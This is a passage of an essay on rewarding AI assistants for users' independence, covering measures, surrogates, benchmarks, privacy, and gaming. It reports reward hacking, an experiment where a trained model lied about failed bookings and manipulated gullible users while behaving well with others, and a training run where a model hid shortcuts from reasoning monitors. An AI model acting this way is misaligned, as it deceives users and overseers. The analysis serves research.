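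Suppose the man predicts on ten evenings an 80% chance that his partner won't answer his message before morning. This happens on three of them, so his score is 0.46, and he would have done better by always saying 50%. If he later puts the chance at 30% and it again happens on three evenings in ten, his score is 0.21. He has begun to judge his situation more accurately without asking the assistant. But for someone who already checks his partner's affection every night, a nightly forecast could become one more way of checking. Asking him to forecast his work deadlines would be safer, although good judgement there might not carry over to his relationship.

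For a single large decision, researchers can ask about regret. On the Decision Regret Scale, developed for medical choices, people rate how far they agree with five statements, including that the decision was right and that they would make the same choice again. Timing matters here too, because the man might regret leaving his partner a week later but be glad of it a year later. He might also regret a sensible decision that turned out badly, or never regret a foolish one. Researchers should therefore also ask him whether the decision felt like his own.

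### Measuring emotional support

An obvious measure of independence in emotional support is whether people see more of others. Zhao and colleagues asked participants how many people they had interacted with and how long they had spent socialising, using short surveys on most days so that participants didn't have to recall two weeks at once. Self-reports still need checking where possible. After the trial, the 14-day group said they were using AI less than the comparison group, but the usage data that some of them shared showed no clear difference.

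Loneliness and well-being have established questionnaires. Anderson and colleagues suggest two for well-being, the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA-Profiler. Their reliability has two parts. The first is consistency, or how well a person's answers to different items agree, where 1 is the maximum and researchers usually want at least 0.7. The other is stability, the correlation between a person's scores on two dates. These are the figures from the scales' developers:

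| Scale | What it asks | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Regret Scale | Agreement with 5 statements about one decision | 0.81 to 0.92 | Depends on when people are asked |
| UCLA Loneliness Scale, third version | How often 20 things are true, such as lacking companionship | 0.89 to 0.94 | 0.73 over a year |
| Satisfaction with Life Scale | Agreement with 5 statements, such as that life is close to ideal | 0.87 | 0.82 over two months |
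| PERMA-Profiler | 23 questions, mostly on positive emotion, absorption, relationships, meaning and accomplishment | Above 0.9 overall, about 0.7 for absorption | Varies by part |

A reliable scale can still miss the relevant change. Zhao and colleagues found less loneliness after two weeks without AI but no clear change in emotional state or general well-being, so a developer who had used only a life-satisfaction scale would have concluded that nothing happened. Loneliness scores can also improve because the assistant provides company, so the developer should collect them while it is switched off.

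The developer should also measure distress during the removal period. Sharma and colleagues applied a four-step reliance scale to transcripts, and a developer could turn it into questions about how people are coping, to be asked on the second day and the last. If the man sleeps badly for two nights and then normally, he is probably less dependent than someone who is still sleeping badly on the twelfth. The developer should consider his answers alongside his contact with other people, since he may have slept well only because his partner reassured him every evening.

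How much people use AI before it is taken away may be a poor guide to how they fare without it. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, people's usual daily time on AI did not predict how much their loneliness fell, but those who had had a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more. The researchers suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time.

### Quick signals for slow outcomes

Training needs a score for every conversation, so waiting months for each result is too slow. A developer could instead look for a surrogate, an early signal that predicts the later outcome. Suppose that in past trials, students who explained a step in their own words during the chat later averaged 80% on a test without the assistant, while the others averaged 50%. If a new version gets more students to explain a step, the developer can predict the whole group's average score without waiting for the test.

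The prediction is valid only if the version affects the later score entirely through the signal:

E(later score | signal, version) = E(later score | signal)

Here E means the average. Among students who explain a step, later scores must be the same on average whichever version they used, and the same must hold among students who don't. The statistician Ross Prentice set out a condition of this kind for medical trials in 1989. The relationship between explaining and later scores must also be the same for today's students as for those in the earlier trials.

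| | Share who explain a step | Later score if they do | Later score if they don't | Predicted average | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 30% | 80% | 50% | 59% | 59% |
| New version | 60% | 80% | 50% | 68% | 68% |
| Version trained on the signal | 90% | 55% | 50% | 77% | 54.5% |

In the last row, the assistant has learned an easy way to get explanations, which is to tell the student what to do with the 2x and then ask her what they just did with it. She repeats the sentence and it counts as an explanation, but she learns less than before. Explaining used to be a sign that a student had thought about the problem, and because of the training it no longer is. This can happen without anyone trying to exploit the measure.

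Medicine has a well-known example. Doctors used to give heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because those with more irregular beats were more likely to die. In a large trial in the late 1980s, two of the drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but patients taking them died at more than twice the rate of those on a placebo.

For loneliness, a surrogate might be people's satisfaction with their social lives after a week. In an exploratory analysis, Zhao and colleagues found that this accounted for part of the later fall in loneliness, and time spent socialising for a smaller part. But if the break also reduced loneliness in other ways, neither measure would capture those effects. After each major round of training, a developer would have to recheck any surrogate by running a small removal trial with the new version, because the surrogate may no longer work.

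### What benchmarks test

Several benchmarks score assistants on behaviour that might support independence. They involve no real users, so they take days instead of months. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests six behaviours, such as encouraging learning and leaving important decisions to the user. It uses 500 messages for each behaviour, filtered from a larger set that GPT-4.1 wrote as imaginary users. Another model, o3, graded each reply by deducting points from 10. HumaneBench, from the company Building Humane Technology, uses 800 scenarios and eight principles, which include respecting users' attention and enhancing their abilities. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) is the newest and largest, built from 26 earlier benchmarks, including HumaneBench. In its tests, a model plays a user who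 pressures the assistant for up to six turns.

| | HumanAgencyBench | HumaneBench | ImpactBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 3,000 single messages | 800 scenarios, each under three kinds of instruction | 48,540 conversations testing 809 behaviours |
| Assistants tested | 25, from 2025 and earlier | 14 at first, later 15 | 10, from 2026 |

The assistants generally did badly at supporting learning on HumanAgencyBench, averaging 33.5%. The best, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 62%. The assistants typically explained everything and then gave the answer, even though the imaginary user had asked for guidance without the answer, so a low score partly means that the assistant ignored a request. Our student asks for the answer, which is a harder case. Newer models also did badly on ImpactBench. They showed the desired behaviour in 45.9% of the learning tests that looked for it, and avoided the harmful behaviour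 in only 16.3% of the learning tests that looked for that. Both rates were the lowest of the 14 subjects covered.

On HumanAgencyBench's test of leaving important decisions to the user, Anthropic's models averaged 59.5% and xAI's 17.8%. Assistants often expressed hesitation but then recommended a course of action. This can also develop over a conversation. In an example from ImpactBench, an assistant gave a user a balanced way of thinking about a job offer, but when the user pressed for a definite answer, it told them to turn the offer down.

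MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* reports that assistants giving emotional support often encouraged healthy ways of coping, but avoided inviting the user to keep talking in only 1.7% of relevant tests. Building Humane Technology's *Can AI Be Humane?* also reports that nearly every model was weak on respecting users' attention. Behaviour can get worse between versions. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on HumanAgencyBench's test of keeping social boundaries, but the later Claude Sonnet 4 scored 12.7%.

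HumaneBench also tests how easily instructions can change a model's behaviour. All 14 models in its first release behaved acceptably by default, and their scores rose by 17% on average when they were told to follow the benchmark's principles. When told to disregard those principles, 71% became actively harmful. *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?* (Rumage, 2025) describes later results in which only four of 15 models still behaved acceptably when told to disregard the principles. So even if a developer trained an assistant to build independence, a company building an app on it might be able to undo the training with a paragraph of instructions.

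The grading is reasonable but not precise. HumanAgencyBench's grader scored 0.58 for agreement with the average of several human raters, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Individual raters scored 0.32 against the average of the others. ImpactBench's grader matched the majority verdict of an outside expert panel in 83.3% of the cases reviewed, but the experts' agreement with one another ranged from 0.12 to 0.54 depending on the behaviour. Some of the error may come from the questions, since people disagree about what counts as fostering dependence.

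The more serious limitation is that these benchmarks test what an assistant says, not how it affects people. MIT Media Lab states that passing a test of support for agency doesn't show that users become more autonomous. It adds that its scores don't estimate how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because they come from deliberate stress tests. Sturgeon and colleagues advise developers against training towards their benchmark's scores and call for randomised trials.

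A benchmark score is therefore a surrogate that nobody has yet validated. Researchers could start by randomly assigning students to assistants with very different scores for learning, then testing the students a month later without the assistants. If the students with the higher-scoring assistants did no better, the developer would know not to rely on the score.

### The privacy cost of following people

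To find out how the man is doing after three months, a developer has to link his answers in June to his use of the assistant in March. It would then hold his loneliness scores, his regrets and perhaps a count of the nights he asked whether his partner loved him. Many people would not want such a record to exist, since a hacker might steal it or a court might demand it. His partner might also find the follow-up message on his phone. If the developer kept the conversations too, it would hold messages from his partner, who never agreed to take part.

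Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-up is noisy and sensitive. They reply that developers already train on engagement and retention, which can also shape people's lives over the long run and which nobody audits. They propose voluntary follow-ups that collect as little data as possible. Developers would first use these to evaluate assistants, and would use them for training only once they had been validated.

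Researchers can often collect less data. A university could store the survey answers under random codes and send the developer only the average for each version. The student's record needs to include only two test scores and the version she used, not her chats. For the man, the researchers could store how many people he saw that week without their names, and delete everything on a date he knew in advance. At their last follow-up, Zhao and colleagues let people choose whether to share how long they had spent on ChatGPT and how many messages they had sent, and 326 of 442 did.

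Deciding when to ask for consent is harder. Guingrich and Graziano waited until the end of their trial to ask participants for permission to read their conversations with Replika, so that people would talk naturally during the trial. By then participants knew what they had said and could refuse, but some may have felt uncomfortable being asked.

Opting in also makes the results less representative, because people with the most to hide may decline. If the developer randomly assigns versions among the volunteers, the comparison is still fair, though it may not apply to everyone else. Comparing two versions takes about a thousand volunteers. Training directly on what happens to people months later would probably take far more, and the developer would need records linking each volunteer's conversations to those outcomes.

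## How could such an objective be gamed?

An assistant can raise its score without achieving what the developer wanted, as the simulated bicycle did by riding in circles. Researchers call this gaming, or reward hacking.

### Shrinking the gap

An assistant rewarded for shrinking the gap between users' assisted and unassisted performance could do so by giving worse help. If a student solves 95% of problems with the assistant and 40% without it, worse help would narrow the gap by lowering the 95%.

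| | With the assistant | Without it | Gap | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 1.35 |
| The student learns | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 1.65 |
| The assistant gets worse | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1.05 |

A reward for closing the gap would score the last two rows equally, but the last row is much easier to reach because the assistant only has to make more mistakes. Raising the student's own score by 30 points might take a term of good teaching. The gap is therefore unsuitable as a reward. Rewarding a weighted sum of the two success rates, as in the ten-week algebra example, would score the two rows differently because every wrong answer in the homework lowers the reward.

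### Shortcuts around other measures

An assistant rewarded for fewer visits can earn that reward by being tiresome, like the version that lectured people. If the developer instead measures how much of the work people do themselves, the assistant can raise its score by withholding help. Suppose the score is the share of lines in a solution that the student typed. An assistant that answers every question with another question gets 100%, even if the student types four wrong lines and gives up.

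An assistant can also raise the average improvement by favouring users who would have improved anyway. Suppose 50 students would gain 30 points over a term whatever the assistant did, and another 50 would gain 5. The average gain is 17.5 points. If the assistant is curt with students who make a lot of mistakes, and 40 of those who would gain 5 points leave before the final test, the average for the remaining 60 rises to almost 26. Nobody has learned anything extra, and the developer would discover this by also testing the students who left.

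A test the student takes without the assistant is harder to game, but the assistant can still teach to it. It could drill her in one type of equation until she did well on Thursday's test, but she would still fail the transfer test about phone plans.

Scores that a program calculates from the text of a reply are probably the easiest to game, because using the right phrases may be enough to raise them. In the earlier example of Manir and Oates's formula, the reply telling the man that his partner obviously loves him, and that he can ask any time, scored −1.50. Suppose the assistant drops the invitation and instead tells him that he knows his relationship best and can trust his own judgement. If the rating models then raise autonomy from 2 to 4 and lower dependency from 4 to 2, the reply scores 2.50. That is higher than the 2.15 for the reply that asked how he could get through the next hour,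 even though the man still gets his usual reassurance.

If the objective rewarded the assistant each time it suggested seeing other people, the assistant could end every reply by recommending a friend or a therapist, even when an accountant asked about spreadsheets. Users would soon learn to skip the last line. Someone with a dangerous partner, or with no friends, would get the same advice as everyone else.

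A developer who measured independence by asking people how independent they felt would reward the assistant for persuading them that they were. The assistant could write out a full solution, then congratulate the student on having more or less solved the problem herself. She might then rate her ability at 8 out of 10 but get only 5 out of 10 problems right on her own. She would find out when she took Thursday's test. The man has no such test, so an assistant that convinced him he had become self-reliant could fool both him and the developer for months.

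### Training on users who are easy to manipulate

These shortcuts are hypothetical, but models have learned similar ones in experiments. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model talked to the users, and the researchers selected the conversations with the best and worst ratings. They then trained the model to reply more like it had in the best conversations and less like it had in the worst, and started the next round with the updated model.

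The researchers chose four settings in which they expected trouble. In the first, users in therapy-like chats wanted approval for something harmful, such as taking drugs. In the second, users asked the model to book a ticket or a table, but the booking system returned an error that only the model could see. In the third, users asked for advice about a risky action, and in the fourth, they raised a political question.

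Before training, the model behaved well in almost all of these conversations. Within a few rounds, it had learned to lie about failed bookings and encourage people's harmful ideas. It told a chef who had survived an overdose that a small hit of heroin would help him impress a food critic. In the advice setting, it played down risks because the simulated users who took them enjoyed themselves and gave higher ratings for the rest of the conversation.

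In those experiments every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for the therapy-like chats. The researchers therefore ran a version in which only 2% of users did so and the rest gave sensible ratings. The model's input also included notes on each user's history that could be used to tell the two groups apart. It learned to manipulate the 2% and behave properly with everyone else. When a user confessed to shouting at his staff and his wife, the model offered to help him explore his anger if the notes suggested he was independent, but blamed his family and staff and told him to assert his dominance if they suggested he was gullible.

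The researchers mixed ordinary safety data into every round of training, but this did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This worked better, though none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the trained model stopped lying about bookings but, more subtly, started talking people out of them. When it couldn't get tickets for a film festival, for example, it suggested that so many subtitles might be tiring.

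Standard tests mostly missed the change. On one test of sycophancy, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.14 and the model that manipulated 2% of its users scored 0.13. A model with the extra safety training scored 0.06, so it looked better than the original but was still harmful in the therapy-like chats.

The researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users, so these experiments can't show how many real people would reward such replies. They also used a small model and rewarded it for users' approval, not their independence. But the 2% result suggests that a few such people could be enough. If the assistant were rewarded for how independent users said they felt, it would gain most from users who are easy to convince, like the man who already takes its word about his relationship.

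### Penalising a visible sign

A developer who noticed one of these shortcuts might simply penalise it, but that can go wrong, as a training run at Google shows. Models often write out their reasoning before answering, and developers can read it to look for cheating, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this written reasoning during the run.

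According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the run was small and not part of any released model. During training, the model's use of words connected with cheating fell by 61%. However, signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those signs tracked the true number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were about 126 at the end, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. In a similar run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often throughout, so the penalty probably caused the model to mention them less. Google cites this case as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

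A developer could make the same mistake with dependence. Suppose the developer finds that assistants which foster dependence often tell people to come back any time, and penalises that phrase. The assistant might stop saying it but still give the man a verdict on his partner every night. He would be no less dependent, and the developer would have lost a warning sign. The developer would do better to keep counting the phrase without penalising it, and look for whatever in the training encourages the verdicts.

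### Facebook's reward for human connection

The closest precedent for rewarding human connection on a large scale is Facebook's change to its News Feed. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that product teams would aim to help people have more "meaningful social interactions" instead of helping them find relevant content. Fortune (2018) reported that the change was likely to reduce the time people spent on the site.

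*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents, describes how Facebook scored interactions with a post. A "like" was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare 30. Facebook then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group. Before that adjustment, a political post that drew long, furious comments from twenty people would earn 600 points, compared with 20 for a holiday photo that twenty friends liked.

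According to the documents, Facebook also made the change because people had been commenting and sharing less. The change slowed the decline in comments, and the number of daily users mostly improved, though people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Users also found posts from people close to them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse, and Facebook's researchers found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

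Publishers and political parties had adapted to Facebook's new formula. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the change. Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the formula "isn't actually rewarding content that drives meaningful social interactions". Peretti, whose company had lost traffic, and the parties all had reason to blame an algorithm, but Facebook's own data scientists reached a similar conclusion.

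Later research from outside the company partly supports this account. Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, studied the public pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed. After the change, politics made up a larger share of the posts from those pages than earlier trends predicted, by 15.5% in the first year and 22.1% by the fourth. The number of political posts hardly changed, but there were fewer posts about everything else, perhaps because pages about cooking or pets posted less once fewer people saw their posts. The researchers could see what the pages published but not what appeared in anyone's feed.

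Miami University's *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility* (2022) reports that people shared local Republican parties' posts twice as often as local Democratic parties' posts in the first half of 2019. A year earlier, the Democrats had been ahead. The timing roughly fits the algorithm change but doesn't show what caused the reversal.

Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions. In an internal memo, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, the company argued that American polarisation began decades before social media and has fallen in some countries where social media is popular. Experiments during the 2020 election partly support this. University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that changing the algorithm for a few months strongly affected what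 people saw but was unlikely to change their political attitudes. However, Facebook's reply doesn't answer the complaint that the measure failed at its purpose, because a formula can reward angry posts without being the main cause of a country's divisions.

Facebook was slow to correct the formula. In spring 2020 it removed the boost that posts about politics and health got if they were likely to spread through long chains of shares. According to Hagey and Horwitz, Zuckerberg declined to extend this change to other subjects if it would reduce engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2021 Facebook stopped ranking political posts higher because it expected them to attract comments and shares.

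An assistant could game a similar measure with less outside help. Publishers and political parties had to discover that Facebook's formula rewarded anger, whereas training would adjust the assistant directly. Suppose the developer counted messages between the man and his partner as a sign of connection. A quarrel by text might produce sixty messages in an evening, while a quiet dinner together would produce none.

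### Changing the person who judges

A developer might hope to avoid all this by asking people whether the assistant has been good for them. But months of conversations can change what people want, and therefore how they answer. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse this problem mathematically. They write R_θ for the score a person gives to what the assistant does, where θ stands for the person's preferences, beliefs and mood at the time. The assistant's actions can change θ, so the developer has to decide which θ should count:

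Judged at each moment: R_θ0 + R_θ1 + R_θ2 + …, with a new θ at every step

Judged from the start: the same sum, using θ0 at every step

Judged from the end: the same sum, using the final θ at every step

In their example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first he would score this at −100, but seeing them once turns him into a believer, who scores each further helping at +100. If leaving him alone counts as 0, ten rounds of conspiracy theories score as follows:

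| Whose preferences count | Total score |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | 800 |
| Bob's at the end | 1,000 |
| Bob's at the start | −1,000 |

Two of the three totals reward the system for converting him. Carroll and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF is closest to judging from the end, because people rate a conversation after it has affected them.

Judging the system by Bob's original preferences instead would trap him if he started out believing in conspiracy theories. The system would keep feeding them to him, and would try to restore his belief if he changed his mind. This standard can also make people miserable. In another example, Derek has always wanted to be a poet but would hate living as one. Judged by his original ambition, the system should push him into poetry and keep him there.

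The same choice arises with the man who asks the assistant about his partner every night. In March he wants to stop asking. By June the assistant may have taught him to see the question as a harmless comfort, and he would sincerely say that the assistant had helped. He would say the same if he had instead learned something real about himself and rightly changed his mind.

Rewarding independence doesn't remove this problem, because the assistant could also teach people to want independence. The accountant might come to feel that a competent person writes her own scripts. She might then take a course she never asked for and thank the assistant for it.

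### Ignoring some kinds of influence

One remedy is to ignore some effects of the assistant's actions when scoring it. In the man's case, the developer would estimate how his wishes would have changed between March and June without the assistant, and use those wishes to score the conversations. Talking him into enjoying reassurance would then not raise the assistant's score.

Nobody can observe what Derek would have been like without the assistant, so the developer would have to guess. Carroll and colleagues also point out that this approach gives up on helping people improve their preferences beyond what would have happened anyway. And it doesn't prevent influence as a side effect, as when the system pursues Derek's ambition and changes him in the process.

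Training for independence raises a further difficulty because its whole aim is to influence people. The developer would want to count changes in what the student can do and ignore changes in how capable she thinks she is. Those are fairly easy to separate in algebra. They may be harder to separate for the man, because believing that he can get through the night without an answer could be a large part of being able to.

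### Setting limits

A developer could also set limits instead of asking for as much of something as possible. Carroll and colleagues consider an assistant that pleases people as much as it can without changing their preferences from what they would otherwise have been. They also propose a rule that allows influence only if every version of the person would be at least as well off, by that version's own standards, as with no assistant. Those versions would include both the man in March and the man he might become in June.

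Such rules are safe but may permit very little. In Bob's case, the second rule permits only doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each one either could reward undesirable influence or was too cautious to be much use.

Simpler limits are more practical. A developer could cap the assistant's reward once the student gets 80% right alone, so that the assistant gains nothing by using tricks to raise the score further. But someone has to choose the threshold, and the cap doesn't help if a trick is also the quickest way to reach it. A ban can fail in a similar way, as when Williams and colleagues' model stopped lying about bookings and began discouraging users from making them.

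### Keeping some measures out of training

Since training on a measure can spoil it, a developer can keep another measure out of training. For example, it might train on quick signals from conversations and use a withdrawal test only to check the result. A slow check can reveal effects that a quick one misses. Cunningham and colleagues describe how Facebook removed some of its filters for low-quality posts from a randomly chosen group of users. After a month these users were more active on most measures, but after two years they were less active than everyone else, so the first month's results alone would have misled the company.

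A reserve measure becomes less reliable if the developer keeps using it to choose between versions. Suppose 20 versions are equally good, and chance typically moves each one's test result by about 2 points in either direction. The top version will typically score almost 4 points above average. A developer who releases it has chosen it because of chance, and choosing this way also tends to favor any version that happens to game the test. Fresh tests on new people would help, but each would take another three months or so.

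The developer also has to pick the right measure. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) found that Twitter's engagement ranking amplified angry political posts that users didn't prefer. Ranking posts by users' stated preferences reduced the anger, but it may also have shown them more posts that agreed with their existing views. An assistant that did well in a survey of its users could similarly be reinforcing what they already believe.

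### Bringing in outside testers

Outside testers have less reason than developers do to choose a flattering measure, and developers already use outside testers for some risks. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon includes a section on independent testing for harmful manipulation. A university could similarly run the withdrawal test for an assistant and keep the questions secret from the developer.

Testers can only examine the data they can get. Zaman and colleagues had to ask Facebook users to donate lists of the pages they followed, and got the posts through CrowdTangle, a tool that Meta closed in August 2024. For an assistant, the shortage of data could hide the worst cases. Williams and colleagues' model behaved normally unless there were signs that a user was easy to manipulate, so testers who wrote their own questions would probably have passed it. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting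 conversations like those used in training, but outsiders can do this only if the developer shares them.

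## When is it wrong to reduce a person's reliance?

Even a reward that no assistant could game would be wrong for some users. The case for training assistants to reduce reliance has three premises:

1. People have long-term interests in being capable and in being connected to other people.
2. Relying on an assistant can damage those interests.
3. The assistant can tell when this is happening.

The first premise is plausible, but nobody has an interest in acquiring every ability. Manzini and colleagues count personal growth among the values a good relationship with an assistant should respect, but they reject the idea that all users should want to improve themselves. The experiments on fractions and on two weeks without AI support the second premise only for some people and some kinds of use.

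The third premise is the weakest. Anderson and colleagues suggest watching for repeated requests for reassurance, disrupted sleep, and dependence on the assistant for ordinary decisions. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) closely examined 12 people whose transcripts with AI companions showed signs of harm. These people tended to treat the chatbot as a real companion, trust it, and tell it private things, but many people who come to no harm presumably do the same.

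Severe dependence is also rare, at about 1 in 2,500 conversations in Sharma and colleagues' data, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 95% of severe cases and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 250,000 conversations it would flag 95 severe cases and about 2,500 others, so 96% of its flags would be wrong. That might be tolerable if a flag only led the assistant to ask a question, but not if it led the assistant to withhold help.

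Someone could also accept all three premises and still deny that an assistant has any business acting on them.

### Skills people can afford to lose

The accountant makes her living from people who would rather not do their own accounts, and few people would say she should turn them away until they have learned bookkeeping. People can become good at one thing because they rely on others for the rest. Suppose she would need 100 hours to learn to write her own scripts, and she loses 6 hours a year when the assistant is down. It would take her almost 17 years to recover the time she spent learning.

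In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue that giving up an ability in one task often gives people more control over their larger goals. A programmer who can no longer write code alone may have lost nothing important if she writes better code with AI. The same is true of Sharma and colleagues' example of a person who uses satellite navigation but can't steer by the stars. That person still chooses the destination, can check the position against the coastline, and can carry a spare device.

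Losing a skill becomes a loss of control when people can no longer notice that the tool is wrong or do anything about it. An article from the National Education Policy Center describes Inuit travellers searching for someone in a blizzard. An elder realised that their GPS was leading them towards pressure ridges and dangerous ice, and used the wind and snowdrifts to guide them instead. Without the elder, the travellers would still have chosen their destination, but they wouldn't have known that the route could kill them.

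Such mistakes are hard to notice with AI systems because, as Buijsman and colleagues point out, a wrong answer from an AI usually looks like a right one, whereas a broken shovel looks broken. The accountant keeps control as long as she can see when the totals don't match. The student can't spot a wrong solution, so she has less control than her correct homework suggests.

The man who asks whether his partner loves him could lose more than a skill. Buijsman and colleagues consider losing control over one's decisions and values much worse than losing the ability to code. People can relearn a skill, sometimes just by working without the AI, but someone whose values have shifted may not notice that anything needs repair.

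### Independence through permanent help

Suppose a blind woman has an AI assistant read her mail to her every morning. A reward for unassisted performance would score this as a failure, though the assistant has made her more independent. *Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan* (2025) counts agency and control for disabled people among the biggest benefits of generative AI.

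The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General comment No. 5* (2017) defines independent living as having choice and control over one's life, not only as being able to carry out daily activities by oneself. Someone who gets help with breakfast at an hour they choose can be living more independently than someone who eats without help at the hour an institution sets. The committee calls personal assistance a tool for independent living, as long as the disabled person decides who gives it, when and how.

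*From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (Jang, Carrington and Begel, 2026) analysed 90 papers on technology for disabled people and found that researchers often used "autonomy" to mean doing things without help. But a person who travels "independently" in a powered wheelchair relies on paved roads, electricity and repairs. Jang and colleagues would ask whether people get to decide how something is done rather than whether they can do it alone. They define dependence as living on terms that someone else has imposed. By that definition, an assistant that stopped reading the blind woman her post in order to build her self-reliance would make her more dependent.

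A reward for social skills could do similar harm. *Cripping AI* (2026) criticises systems that train autistic people to behave like non-autistic people. An assistant rewarded for increasing social contact might treat an autistic user's quiet weekend as a problem to solve.

Permanent help still has risks. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites studies of services that describe the world to blind people. The studies found that users relied heavily on these services, which often made errors. *Playing telephone with generative models* (2025) uses the term "compelled reliance" for situations where disabled people can't check what an AI tells them but bear the risk if it is wrong. The blind woman needs a way to check an important letter, such as another app or a person she trusts, rather than less help, which would leave her unable to read it.

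An assistant often can't tell that a user is disabled. Someone with dyslexia who asks it to correct every email looks much like someone avoiding practice, and asking why they want help would press them to disclose something private. This is a good reason to give help by default and coach only people who want to learn.

### Relying on other people

The Prindle Institute (2023) warns against running every decision past an AI companion, citing Immanuel Kant's view that people need the courage to use their own understanding. But few people would call it servitude to talk over their decisions with friends.

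Feminist philosophers have long criticised the ideal of the self-made man who needs nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes their alternative, relational autonomy, which holds that people can govern their own lives while depending on others. People learn to think for themselves partly through parents, teachers and friends, though bad relationships can stunt that ability. A man who talks to his brother before every big decision might work out what he wants faster than he would alone.

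This supports helping people connect with others, but it is a poor argument for making them self-sufficient. It also leaves open whether an assistant can fill the brother's role. Manzini and colleagues note that an AI is not vulnerable to a user's disappointment, anger or loss of trust. A brother who gave careless advice would have to face the man's reaction the next time they met.

Some people have friends they could call and would still rather spend the evening with a chatbot. Manzini and colleagues quote a Replika user who complained that people come with "baggage, attitude, ego". If a woman like this is content, an assistant that keeps suggesting a book club is like a relative who can't accept that she is happily single. People also read novels alone, and we don't expect novels to tell them to go out and meet someone.

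Her preference deserves less weight if the chatbot helped create it. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reports that AI companions claimed to need their users, and sometimes said that family or friends would not understand. One constantly asked for reassurance that its user loved it. She may also have stopped wanting friends because she had given up on finding any. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, and an assistant would find it very hard to distinguish from a lasting preference for being alone.

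A developer can remove the pressure without deciding how she should live, by stopping the companion from making such claims. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers, also recommends giving users control over a companion's memory and offering them technical and emotional support for leaving. These changes would make it easier for her to leave without forcing her to.

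### What a person would endorse on reflection

Under the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, acceptable forms of reliance are those a person "would endorse on reflection". Philosophers have defended similar ideas about autonomy. Harry Frankfurt held that a preference is autonomous if the person wholeheartedly identifies with it. Marilyn Friedman held that people are autonomous when they act on wants they have endorsed after reflecting on themselves.

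The test works well for the accountant. If she thought about it for a week, she would almost certainly still want the scripts and not the lessons.

Whether the student would endorse copying depends on what she wants from algebra. If she hopes to pass on Thursday, she would probably reject copying once she saw that it wasn't working. But if she finds algebra pointless and only wants to get through the year, she might endorse it even after careful thought. Copying would then pass the endorsement test even though her school forbids it. Anthropic also allows Claude to infer that dependence isn't in someone's interest, but that means judging what is good for her, which may differ from what she would endorse. Such a judgment is easier to defend if she is a child than if she is an adult.

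At noon the man wishes he could stop asking, but at midnight he wants an answer. Friedman recognises that reflection can end in half-hearted commitment, which describes the man's state but not what the assistant should do. Intense anxiety can distort people's reasoning, which is a reason to favour his noon wish, but if his partner really is deceiving him, he may be calm at noon because he has talked himself out of noticing. Anthropic suggests that Claude provide emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other support. That is sensible, but it doesn't settle whether the assistant should give him a verdict tonight.

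The assistant may also have shaped his reflection. Philosophers use the example of a hypnotist who implants both a desire and wholehearted endorsement of it. The victim passes Frankfurt's test but hardly seems autonomous. John Christman therefore asks whether the person would have resisted the desire if they had paid attention to how it was forming.

People may be unable to answer that question about an AI. Buijsman and colleagues describe an experiment in which people wrote about social media with an assistant that was secretly biased for or against it. Their opinions moved towards the assistant's. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their views, and 30% when it contradicted them.

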